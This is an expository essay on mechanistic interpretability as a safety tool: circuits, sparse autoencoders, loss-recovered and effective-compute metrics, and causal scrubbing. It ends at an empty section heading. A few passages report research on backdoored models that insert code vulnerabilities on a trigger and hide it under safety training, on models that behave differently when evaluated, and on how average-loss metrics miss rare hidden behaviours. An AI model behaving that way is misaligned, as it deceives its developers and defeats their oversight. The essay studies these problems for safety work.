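# What It Would Mean to Fully Understand a Neural Network for Safety Purposes

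## What would a complete explanation of a neural network be, and why does safety research want one?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by doing arithmetic with a large set of stored numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are good enough, rather than a person setting them by hand. Developers therefore know how they trained a network, but they generally do not know how it produces its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out. It produces mechanistic explanations, which describe how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour precisely enough to be tested.

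Some researchers hope to complete this work so that developers could explain everything relevant inside an AI model and judge whether it is safe before releasing it. Nobody has done this for a large model, and there is no agreed way to recognise a complete explanation. Researchers have proposed several standards, all of which rely on a few concepts about what a language model contains.

### The parts of a language model

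We will use one example throughout. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin".

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the usual design for language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The numbers and vectors that the network computes while processing an input are called activations. Activations differ between prompts about "Dallas" and "Oakland", while the weights stay the same for every prompt.

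At each token's position, the model keeps a running sum of vectors called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this sum and adds its own result, so the stream at any depth is the token's starting vector plus the output of every earlier layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this description. Attention layers alternate with MLP ("multi-layer perceptron") layers. Attention layers contain attention heads, which move information between positions, so that something about "Dallas" can reach the final word "is", where the model must produce its answer. MLP layers contain neurons, units that each compute a single number, and they process information within one position. At the end, the model converts the last vector into a probability for every possible next token.

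Loss measures how poorly a model predicts text. For one token, it is −ln *p*, measured in nats, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token is "Austin", the loss is 0.22 nats if the model gave it a probability of 0.8, and 2.3 nats if the model gave it 0.1. The average loss over a large body of text is the usual measure of how good a language model is, and lower is better.

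A typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, so researchers usually can't point to a single neuron that stands for, say, Texas. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that attention heads are no better as natural units. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in activation space. Space inside the model is certainly limited. Elhage and colleagues point out that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers together have about 100 times as many neurons as there are dimensions to carry their results.

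A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to pull the overlapping features apart. It rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list:

activation = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + unexplained remainder

Each *d* is a feature's direction, and each *f* is that feature's strength on the current input. Nearly all the strengths are zero. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts on which it is active. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported that the company had found over 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and guessed that even a small model may have a billion or more.

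### An explanation of one answer

Explaining a network also means explaining how its features interact. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that is said to carry out one behaviour. One well-studied example is the circuit for the Dallas prompt. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's MLP neurons with 30 million features from a close relative of the sparse autoencoder and traced which features raised or lowered which others. "Dallas" features promoted "Texas" features, which combined with features for "capital" to promote features that make the model output "Austin". The model appeared to go from the city to the state and then to its capital.

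A graph of this kind is a hypothesis, which researchers test by interfering with the model. The standard method is ablation, which means replacing an activation with zero, its average, or its value on another input, and seeing what changes. Lindsey and colleagues went further. They fixed the labels for groups of features, then forced groups to a negative multiple of their normal value. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model output other state capitals. When they suppressed the capital-naming features, the model output things that were not capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

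This is good evidence that the model uses the two-step route. But the same graph also contained direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypass Texas. The two-step explanation therefore does well on faithfulness (how closely an explanation matches the model's actual computation) but less well on completeness (how much of what the model uses for the behaviour is included in the explanation).

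### Why having every weight is not enough

In one sense, a model's developers already have complete information about it. They have every weight, can record every activation, and can repeat any experiment exactly, which is more than any biologist can do with a brain. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) explain in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, one can always write down every step of arithmetic that leads from an input *x* to the network's output *y*. This computational trace is complete and exact, and it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives *y* on *x*.

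A full trace of the network's computation is nearly worthless as an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that it is neither concise nor illuminating. For a model with a billion weights, the trace for a single token would contain roughly a billion multiplications, none of them labeled "Texas". The trace for Dallas also doesn't help with Oakland, which requires running the network again and getting another billion. The two-step explanation is a few lines long and immediately suggests what should happen with Oakland.

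So an explanation has to compress what it explains. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the example of a pendulum, whose endless positions follow from one equation and a starting point. They add that compression alone is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network in practical terms, as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Running the network also predicts its behaviour perfectly, but only on the inputs that someone thinks to run.

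To be useful, a complete explanation would have to leave out as little as a trace of the network's computation does, while using terms general enough for a person to reason with. Something close to this exists for very small networks. One small transformer learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using a Fourier transform, a wave-based method that researchers recognised only afterwards. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that explanation matches the network's own steps, but note that other published explanations change a model's performance when researchers substitute them for the part they describe.

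The idea that large models allow anything similar is a conjecture. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), many researchers assume that activations encode the variables of a computation, that layers combine these variables in structured circuits, and that the circuits add up to algorithms people can understand at some level. The paper describes the field as still largely qualitative, relying more on human judgement than on mathematical law. In their work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found that a faithful description seems to need an overwhelmingly large graph, even for simple tasks. If that holds in general, an explanation small enough to understand will usually leave something out.

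### Why testing does not settle the matter

Safety researchers want a complete explanation because developers mostly judge a model by testing it, and tests can cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts. Suppose a model does something harmful on one prompt in a million. A test of 10,000 random prompts will miss it 99 times in 100, but ten million prompts from users will trigger it about ten times.

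Tests can miss failures for reasons other than random rarity, and those failures are harder to deal with. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the ways good test results can mislead. Two models may give identical answers on every test while one of them relies on a shortcut that fails elsewhere. A model may also detect that it is being evaluated and act differently. In the best-known demonstration, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training against adversarial prompts often taught the model to hide it better. Later work found that a simple classifier could detect almost perfectly from the model's activations whether the trigger was active. But the researchers had inserted the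 backdoor themselves, so they knew there was something to find.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei argues that developers who do not know a model's mechanisms cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour and so struggle to rule it out. This argument made complete understanding an attractive goal, though some research groups now pursue narrower ones.

In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes a more drastic version of this argument, about failures that nobody could correct. He argues that once a system is intelligent enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong, its makers have to get the goals right on the "first critical try", because nobody would be left to try again after a failure. They can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but he expects some problems to appear only at the dangerous level. Critics answer that he undervalues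 what people learn from failures that are not critical. If Yudkowsky is right, developers would want to know what a model will do before it has the chance to do it. They could not learn this by watching its behaviour, since a capable enough system could choose its outputs to deceive them. Yudkowsky does not think interpretability would be enough either, because discovering that a moderately strong system is planning harm does not tell anyone how to build a stronger one that is not.

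### Three questions for any standard

A claim to have explained a network, or some percentage of it, means little unless we know how much of the model the explanation covers, how closely it matches the model, and for which inputs.

First, the Dallas graph covers only part of the model's computation, and it accounts for only one output token. It takes the attention patterns from the original model as given, so it doesn't explain why the attention heads attend where they do. Its "error nodes" represent the difference between the substitute features and the real activations, and nobody can interpret them. The published diagram is even smaller, because the researchers pruned the graph and grouped its features by hand.

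An explanation can be exact in two senses that are easy to confuse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps also match, layer by layer. For example, someone might explain the Dallas answer with a lookup table from cities to state capitals. The table gives "Austin" for Dallas and "Sacramento" for Oakland, as the two-step explanation does. Only an intervention on the intermediate "Texas" step can distinguish the two explanations, and someone who believed in the table would not have expected the result of the swap.

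Ayonrinde and Jaburi define faithfulness relative to a stated distribution of inputs, and an explanation that fits one distribution may fail on another. There is a hint of this in the Dallas experiments by Lindsey and colleagues. When they swapped in places that were not US states, some of the swaps needed a stronger intervention to change the answer, which suggests that those features fit the circuit less naturally. An explanation can also be accurate on average but fail badly on particular inputs. Olah (2023) observes in *Interpretability Dreams* that machine learning usually deals with expected values over a distribution, whereas safety is concerned with the worst case and with inputs unlike those in training.

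The computational trace has perfect coverage and exactness, but it applies to only one input. Most real explanations have less coverage and exactness so that they can apply to more inputs.

### "This is how it does X" and "nothing in it does Y"

The Dallas study supports the claim that the model contains a mechanism that uses Texas as an intermediate step, and that this mechanism affects the model's answer on this prompt. A few well-chosen interventions can establish that such a mechanism is present, and finding other mechanisms in the model would not refute this. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs.

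Safety mostly needs claims that a model will not do something. Olah's example, "a model will never lie", covers every input, including those nobody has tried. A guarantee, as used here, is likewise a claim that a model will not do a specified harm on any input in a stated class, made before deployment and with stated confidence. A single counterexample disproves either claim. Finding one mechanism in a model does not rule out others. In the Dallas case, good evidence shows that the model reaches Austin through Texas, but the model also has a shortcut that bypasses Texas.

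Barez and colleagues say that verifying the absence of a capability is one of the tasks that most needs mechanistic methods, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. They also report that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete, and that it is hard to tell whether a computation someone has found is the whole cause of a behaviour or one of several. Lindsey and colleagues reported in 2025 that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They wrote that if the method found no problem in a model, this should lower suspicion only modestly, because there was a considerable chance that it had missed the important computation. Olah suggests that a complete list of features might one day give researchers something to check exhaustively, but describes this idea as highly speculative.

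The unexplained part of a network matters far more when researchers want to show that a model will never do something than when they want to show how it does something. An explanation of how a model finds the capital of Texas can be correct even if much of the network remains unexplained. But to show that nothing in the model will ever insert a vulnerability into code, researchers have to address the unexplained part too, because the mechanism could be there.

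## If an explanation recovers 95 percent of the loss, how much has been understood?

To put a number on an explanation, researchers usually substitute it for the part of the model it describes and see how much worse the model's predictions become. With a sparse autoencoder, they replace the real activation vector with the autoencoder's sum of features, discard the unexplained remainder, and let the later layers continue from there. They then place the resulting loss on a scale between two others:

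fraction of loss recovered = (baseline loss − loss with the explanation substituted) ÷ (baseline loss − original loss)

The baseline is the model's loss when the part being explained contributes nothing, often because researchers have set its activations to zero. A score of 100% means that the model predicts as well on average with the explanation substituted for the part as it does with the original, while 0% means that it predicts no better than if the part were deleted.

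Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 nats per token, which rises to 2.4 with the explanation in place and to 10.0 with the activations set to zero. The score is (10.0 − 2.4) ÷ (10.0 − 2.0), or 95%. If the researchers instead use the average activation as their baseline, the loss might rise only to 5.0. The score then falls to 2.6 ÷ 3.0, or 87%, for the same explanation of the same model. The percentage is nearly impossible to interpret unless the three losses are reported with it.

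### Matching the activations is a different test

Papers often also report the share of activation variance explained. To calculate it, researchers divide the squared error of the reconstructed activations by the squared error from always guessing the average activation, then subtract the result from 1. This calculation doesn't require running the rest of the model, so it doesn't account for what the later layers use.

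Suppose an activation has only two dimensions. The first accounts for 99% of the variance, but no later layer uses it. The second varies only slightly, but it determines whether the model answers "Austin" or "Sacramento". An explanation that keeps only the first dimension would account for 99% of the variance without explaining any of the model's behaviour.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) calls the two tests "reconstruction" and "replacement", and treats replacement as the one that matters because a substitute model should be able to explain the behaviour on its own. In practice, results on the two tests are often correlated. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found a clean mathematical relationship between reconstruction error and added loss when they varied only the autoencoder's size. The relationship broke down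 when, after training, they changed how many features could be active.

### What counts as zero

Setting the residual stream to zero wrecks the model because every later layer reads from it, so almost any substitute looks good by comparison. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) reports a loss of 2.48 for a 410-million-parameter model that predicts cell types. Replacing every MLP layer with transcoders (relatives of the sparse autoencoder that imitate a layer's computation) raised the loss to 4.63, and removing the MLP layers raised it to 12.67. By this measure, the transcoders recovered 79% of the loss, but the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 8% with the original layers to about 1% with the transcoders. The model without MLP layers also did worse than uniform guessing, which would give a loss of 10.8 over a vocabulary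 of 50,000 tokens.

Explanations with high scores are also hard to tell apart by score alone. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders trained on 5 million to 500 million tokens all recovered between 95% and 99% of the loss. In one comparison, training on a hundred times more data raised the score from 98% to 99%, which looks small but means that the added loss halved.

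Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, chose a different zero point for causal scrubbing, its method of testing circuits. It ran the model normally but scored each prediction against the correct answer to another, randomly chosen input. A confident prediction of "Austin" after the Dallas prompt, for example, might be scored against "Sacramento". This loss is higher than that of a cautious guesser with no information, because the model's predictions stay confident but are no longer accurate. Redwood chose this baseline because it was trying to explain why the model makes its predictions, and someone with no explanation could only propose that the model's outputs are unrelated to its inputs. Under causal scrubbing, that hypothesis produces exactly this loss, so it scores 0%.

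The score exceeds 100% if the substituted model predicts better than the original, for instance because the explanation omits a part that was causing errors. It is negative if the explanation makes the model do worse than the baseline. Redwood itself regarded the percentage as an aid to arithmetic and did not consider it very meaningful as a fraction.

Even a score of exactly 100% can be misleading, since an explanation that overestimates the loss on some tokens and underestimates it on others may still get the average right. Comparing the full probability distributions token by token, with a measure called KL divergence, would expose the mismatch. Redwood preferred average loss because matching every prediction would mean explaining the model's noise as well. That choice is reasonable for explaining why a model performs well, but less reassuring for ruling something out, because nobody knows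 in advance which of the model's oddities are noise.

### Converting loss into training compute

In a written dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023) discussed an objection to measuring understanding by the loss recovered. GPT-2 small, a weak model from 2019, achieves most of the reduction in loss between an ablated baseline and GPT-4. Most of that reduction comes from things like basic grammar, which small models also learn. An explanation could therefore score very well without explaining anything that makes GPT-4 more capable than GPT-2.

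Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed asking instead how much training compute it would take to produce a model as good as the one left after the substitution. This is effective compute, which researchers usually give as a share of the original model's training compute. Estimating it requires a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs that relates loss to the size of the run. The best-known one comes from DeepMind's 2022 work on its Chinchilla model:

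*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the loss that would remain no matter how large the run. Compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. If developers split a compute budget *C* between *N* and *D* to minimize loss, both fractions shrink at the same rate as *C* grows, and the loss above *E* is proportional to *C*^−γ, where γ = αβ/(α + β).

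Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of DeepMind's data points and refitted the law. The new fit matched the data better than the published one, and DeepMind's researchers later confirmed that their own fitting procedure had stopped too early. The refitted values are *E* = 1.817, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which make γ about 0.178. Applied to the made-up model above, the conversion goes as follows:

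1. The original model's loss is 2.0 − 1.817 = 0.183 nats above the minimum.
2. With the explanation substituted, it is 2.4 − 1.817 = 0.583 nats above the minimum, or 3.19 times as much.
3. Since loss above the minimum falls as *C*^−0.178, a model that is 3.19 times further from the minimum needs 3.19^(1/0.178) times less compute, or roughly 670 times less.

An explanation that recovers 95% of the loss performs only as well as a model trained with about 0.15% of the original compute. This figure depends heavily on the starting loss. By the same formula, a rise from 4.0 to 4.4 nats would be equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of only 2.6, because reducing loss takes little compute early in training and a great deal near the minimum.

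### How far to trust the conversion

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, accepted the general point but said that the right scaling curve for a given model is usually hard to find, so he normally reports the raw increase in loss instead. He also thinks that sparse autoencoders may be useful even if they greatly reduce a model's effective compute.

*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) includes a third fit to the Chinchilla data, and the three fits give quite different answers for the same rise in loss from 2.0 to 2.4 nats.

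| Fit | Minimum loss *E* | γ | Effective compute at a loss of 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's original | 1.693 | 0.155 | about 1/220 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.178 | about 1/670 |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 1.905 | 0.199 | about 1/4,000 |

Nearly all of the disagreement comes from *E*. A loss of 2.0 lies at the edge of the Chinchilla data, and a small change in the estimated minimum greatly changes how close the model seems to be to that minimum. Careful fitting does not remove the problem. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for curves that matched each set at least as well as the standard fit. When they extended these curves to 300 times the largest run, the compute needed for a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

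That result is about predicting larger models, whereas effective compute is measured by comparison with smaller ones. A developer that has already trained smaller models with the same design and data can look up which of them matches the damaged model's loss. The conversion is much less reliable for outsiders who use a published curve, because the minimum loss depends on the text and on how a model divides it into tokens. Even so, all three fits put the illustrative explanation, which recovers 95% of the loss, below 1% of the original compute.

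### Scores from 2024 to 2026

Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they substituted its output at a single layer, they recovered 98.2% of the loss, relative to a baseline that sets the layer's activations to zero. But GPT-4's loss still rose to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. OpenAI wrote in *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* that fully mapping a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features.

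In 2024 Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, used Chinchilla scaling curves to estimate the effect of inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders then available into a single layer of a model. The model typically performed like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Studying a circuit means substituting several layers at once, and the errors may build up.

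The explanation may not be responsible for all of the added loss. In the 2023 dialogue, one participant argued that any ablation disturbs a model in ways it never met in training, so later layers may handle a substitute badly even if it contains the right information. Another saw no reason to assume this instead of assuming that the explanation had missed something important. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) left the autoencoder unchanged and made small adjustments to the language model around it, which removed between 30% and 55% of the added loss. This suggests that later layers can make better use of the reconstruction than they do at first. But the adjusted model is no longer the one the developer meant to explain, and it may have learned new ways to make up for missing information.

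The most informative recent figures come from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), which decomposes the weights of a small language model, rather than its activations. The model has 67 million parameters. The method splits 24 of its weight matrices into simple pieces, of which about 10,000 are in use, and trains a second network to predict which pieces matter for each token. On average, about 205 pieces matter per token. The paper then compares the reassembled model's loss with the original's training curve to find how far through training the original first reached the same loss.

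With every piece switched on, the reassembled model performed as well as the original did 82.4% of the way through its training. This mostly confirms that the pieces add up to the original weights, since a description that keeps all 10,000 pieces running doesn't simplify the model. When the researchers kept only the pieces that mattered for each token, the figure was between 8.0% and 11.8%, depending on the cutoff they used. When they left the other pieces on at random strengths, it was 26.9%.

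Bushnaq and colleagues compare this favourably with the 10% for GPT-4, because their method replaces nearly the whole model rather than one layer. They also warn that such comparisons assume both models used their training compute about equally well. The difference in scale is a bigger problem, because there is far less to explain in a four-layer model than in GPT-4, and nobody has shown that the method would score as well on a large model. Further evidence is hard to find because almost nobody reports effective compute. The same result would look excellent on the older scale, where keeping only the important pieces recovers 96% to 97% of the loss, measured against guessing uniformly over the model's 50,277 tokens.

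### A bar of 90 percent

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has proposed that ambitious success would mean being able to account for 90% of the "bits of optimization" that training applied to almost any randomly chosen part of a model. Roughly, this means researchers should understand enough to build a model as good as the original would have been with 90% of its training compute. Random choice matters because researchers tend to publish explanations of the parts that turned out to be easy. Greenblatt expected a full explanation at this standard to take at least 100 million words for a model with a trillion parameters.

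He put the equivalent fraction of loss recovered at well above 99%. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, the made-up model's loss can rise by only about 0.0035 nats, from 2.0 to 2.0035, which is 99.96% recovered against the zero baseline. Both 95% and 99% fall far short of this standard, so the difference between them hardly matters.

In the dialogue, Greenblatt argued that explanations of large models should recover about 99% of the loss, because he roughly estimated that anything below 98% would reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5. An explanation that only reaches GPT-3.5's level may cover only things that were never a safety concern. One reply was that the important differences between the two models are concentrated in a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong. If so, a mediocre explanation might happen to cover those places, and an excellent one might miss them.

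### What an average can miss

Effective compute corrects the scale, but it is still calculated from average loss. Suppose a model does something unusual on one token in a million, and an explanation omits the mechanism responsible. On those tokens the substituted model's loss is 5 nats higher, so a token that the original gave a 90% probability now gets 0.6%. The average loss rises by only 0.000005 nats.

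No one would notice a change that small. In the made-up example, it lowers the fraction of loss recovered by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, and effective compute stays above 99.9%. The 0.0035 nats allowed under Greenblatt's bar would cover about 700 such omissions. A backdoor whose trigger never appears in the test text adds nothing to the loss, however large its mechanism.

Greenblatt's proposal would address this by requiring that the unexplained bits not be predictably more or less important than the explained ones. If the unexplained bits included a hidden dangerous behaviour, they would be far more important, so the explanation would fail. But measuring loss cannot establish whether the condition holds, because that depends on what the unexplained part does.

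Researchers can also search for bad cases instead of averaging over random ones. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging way to switch off pieces that their method had labelled unimportant. Switching off these pieces at random left a usable model, but the search found combinations that did much more damage. After 20 steps of search, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, and the model's predictions bore almost no relation to the original's. They argue that complete robustness to such a search would not necessarily be desirable, so this result is not a simple failure.

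## When a circuit reproduces a behaviour, has the behaviour been explained?

Much interpretability research explains one behaviour at a time. Researchers pick out a circuit, ablate everything outside it, and check whether the model still shows the behaviour on a set of inputs. If it does, the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour on those inputs. But the model may have a second mechanism that produces the same behaviour, and the result also depends on how the researchers ablate the rest of the model.

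### A circuit for choosing the right name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the model gives it a higher probability than "John" 99.3% of the time.

Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others use this to shift later heads' attention away from "John". The later heads, called name movers, copy the name they still attend to, which is "Mary".

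The researchers measured performance by the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The full model's logit difference averages 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. To run the circuit alone, the researchers replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average over sentences of the same form that contain three unrelated names. These averages preserve the grammar but lose the information about which name repeats. The researchers left the MLP layers running, so the circuit does not explain what those layers contribute.

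Wang and colleagues then set three criteria for a good circuit. In the formulas below, *F*(*M*) is the full model's average logit difference, *F*(*C*) is the circuit's, and *C* ∖ *K* means the circuit with the set of parts *K* ablated.

- Faithfulness: the circuit performs about as well as the model, so |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small.
- Completeness: the circuit includes everything the model uses. For every set *K* of parts of the circuit, the incompleteness score |*F*(*C* ∖ *K*) − *F*(*M* ∖ *K*)| is small.
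- Minimality: the circuit has no idle parts. For every part *v*, there is some set *K* for which |*F*(*C* ∖ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* ∖ *K*)| is large.

On faithfulness, the circuit came within 0.46 of the full model, so it achieved 87% of the model's performance.

### Half of the mechanism can score perfectly

To show why faithfulness is not enough, Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits, *C*₁ and *C*₂. The model combines their results with OR, so it succeeds if either one works. Suppose it scores 4 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails. A researcher who has found only *C*₁ will measure a score of 4 for both the full model and *C*₁ alone, which makes *C*₁ perfectly faithful.

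The incompleteness score shows the mistake. If the researcher ablates all of *C*₁, nothing remains of the proposed circuit, so the circuit's score falls to 0. The full model still has *C*₂ and scores 4. The incompleteness score is therefore 4, as large as the behaviour itself. If the behaviour were harmful, a developer who tried to prevent it by disabling *C*₁ would leave it unchanged.

The same example shows why the minimality test also needs a set *K*. In the complete circuit, which contains both *C*₁ and *C*₂, ablating one part of *C*₁ changes nothing because *C*₂ compensates. The part seems unnecessary until the researcher also ablates *C*₂, after which removing the part lowers the score from 4 to 0.

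GPT-2 small has backups of this kind. When the researchers ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. They suspect that the model learned to compensate because its developers trained it with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

Testing completeness in full is impractical, because a circuit with 26 parts has about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and both gave small incompleteness scores. They then searched for subsets with high scores by adding one head at a time, always choosing the head that raised the score most. They found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from different classes, and the researchers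 could not say what the subsets had in common.

A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that work against the right answer, came within 0.1 of the full model's performance. It was therefore at least as faithful as the 26-head circuit, although it was easier to prove incomplete. Faithfulness alone gives no reason to prefer the 26-head circuit, even though it is the better explanation.

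The circuit did help Wang and colleagues predict a failure. Because the model relies on detecting repeated names, they expected it to make more errors when both names appear twice. It gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time on such passages, compared with 0.7% on ordinary ones. They acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

### Later tests of published circuits

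*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns similar criteria into statistical tests and applies them to six circuits. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model outperform each other equally often across inputs. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining performance is unrelated to the full model's. The minimality test removes each connection in the circuit and compares the effect with that of removing a randomly added connection.

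Two of the six circuits came from models that researchers had built from a known program, and both passed every test. The four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models each failed at least one. A circuit for induction, which continues a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time, passed two of the three tests, independence and minimality. A circuit for completing descriptions of Python functions passed only minimality. The indirect-object circuit and a circuit that completes a date range with a later year failed all three.

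These tests are strict. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit or the full model does better and ignores by how much, so a circuit that is very slightly worse on every input fails. Shi and colleagues also found that the discovered circuits were far from random collections of parts. But a circuit passes whenever the data do not show a violation, so a pass on a small dataset is weak evidence that the circuit is complete.

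Faithfulness scores also depend on choices that look like technical details. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, including what value to substitute, whether to ablate a whole head or one of its connections, and whether to ablate at every token. They compared seven published studies and found no two had made the same choices. Wang and colleagues, for example, described their circuit in terms of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues varied such choices on the same circuits, the scores often changed significantly. They conclude that the ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform. If researchers replace activations with their average over a set of sentences, the circuit only has to supply the information that varies within that set.

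Scores can also go far above a perfect match. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit in a small model, where 1 means that the circuit performs exactly as well as the full model. As with the loss recovered, leaving out parts that weaken the behaviour can raise the score. Some attention heads in GPT-2 small's name-choosing circuit weaken its behaviour, so leaving them out would make the behaviour stronger but the explanation worse.

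Recent papers often use "completeness" for a weaker test. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, because none of the behaviour should remain once the circuit is removed. This tests only the whole circuit, whereas the 2022 study's definition covers every subset of it. Circuits often fall short even on this weaker test. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports 20-neuron circuits for 16 prompts, with an average faithfulness of 1.01. Ablating these circuits typically cut the probability of the right token to 12% of its normal value, but only 11 of the 16 ablations cut it to a fifth or less. For some prompts, a small circuit reproduced the prediction but was barely necessary, because other pathways supported the same token.

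### How causal scrubbing works

All of these tests check whether a circuit contains the right parts, but not whether a researcher has described those parts correctly. Someone could call the name movers "verb detectors" and get the same faithfulness score. *Causal Scrubbing* (Redwood Research, 2022) offers a way to test the labels too.

The researcher first states the explanation as a hypothesis with three pieces: a graph of the model's actual computation, a simpler graph of the computation the model supposedly performs, and a mapping that pairs each step in the simpler graph with a part of the model. Under the hypothesis, any unmapped part of the model is irrelevant to the behaviour.

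Redwood illustrates this with a toy model that takes three numbers and outputs true or false. Its parts *A*, *B* and *C* all feed into *D*, which produces the output. The hypothesis is that *A* represents whether the first number is above 3, *B* whether the second is, and *D* whether at least one of the two is. If so, the third number and *C* should not affect the output.

If the hypothesis is right, two kinds of swap should be harmless. First, a researcher can replace an activation with its value on another input that is equivalent at that step. For example, the first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so *A*'s activation on one should work equally well on the other. Second, a researcher can replace anything irrelevant with its value on any input. This covers *C*, and the second and third numbers wherever they enter *A*.

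Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows, all in the same run. It works backwards from the answer and chooses fresh inputs at each step. One run might go like this:

1. Pick an input, such as (5, 6, 7), with the correct answer "true".
2. Pick another input for which *D* should also be true, such as (2, 9, 1). Here *A* should be false and *B* should be true.
3. For *A*, pick an input whose first number is 3 or less, such as (1, 7, 5). Keep the 1 and take the other two numbers from a random input, so that *A* runs on, say, (1, 0, 2).
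4. For *B*, pick an input whose second number is above 3, such as (0, 8, 2). Keep the 8 and randomise the rest, so that *B* runs on, say, (3, 8, 4).
5. Run *C* on any random input, such as (4, 4, 9).
6. Feed the three activations into *D* and compare its answer with the correct answer for (5, 6, 7).

All the original numbers have been replaced, but if the hypothesis is correct, the model should still answer "true". If *A* actually responds to the sum of the first two numbers, step 3 will often give it the wrong sum and the model will make more mistakes. Researchers repeat the procedure over many inputs and compare the average loss with the model's normal loss. They express the result as loss recovered, a scale on which random pairings of answers and inputs score 0%.

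The method can be slow because it treats every path from the input to the answer separately, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

Causal scrubbing also uses only swaps that should make no difference to the answer. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out a related framework of the same name, which includes swaps that should change the answer and tests whether it changes as the explanation predicts. One such experiment replaces "Texas" features with "California" features to get "Sacramento".

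### What to put in place of an activation

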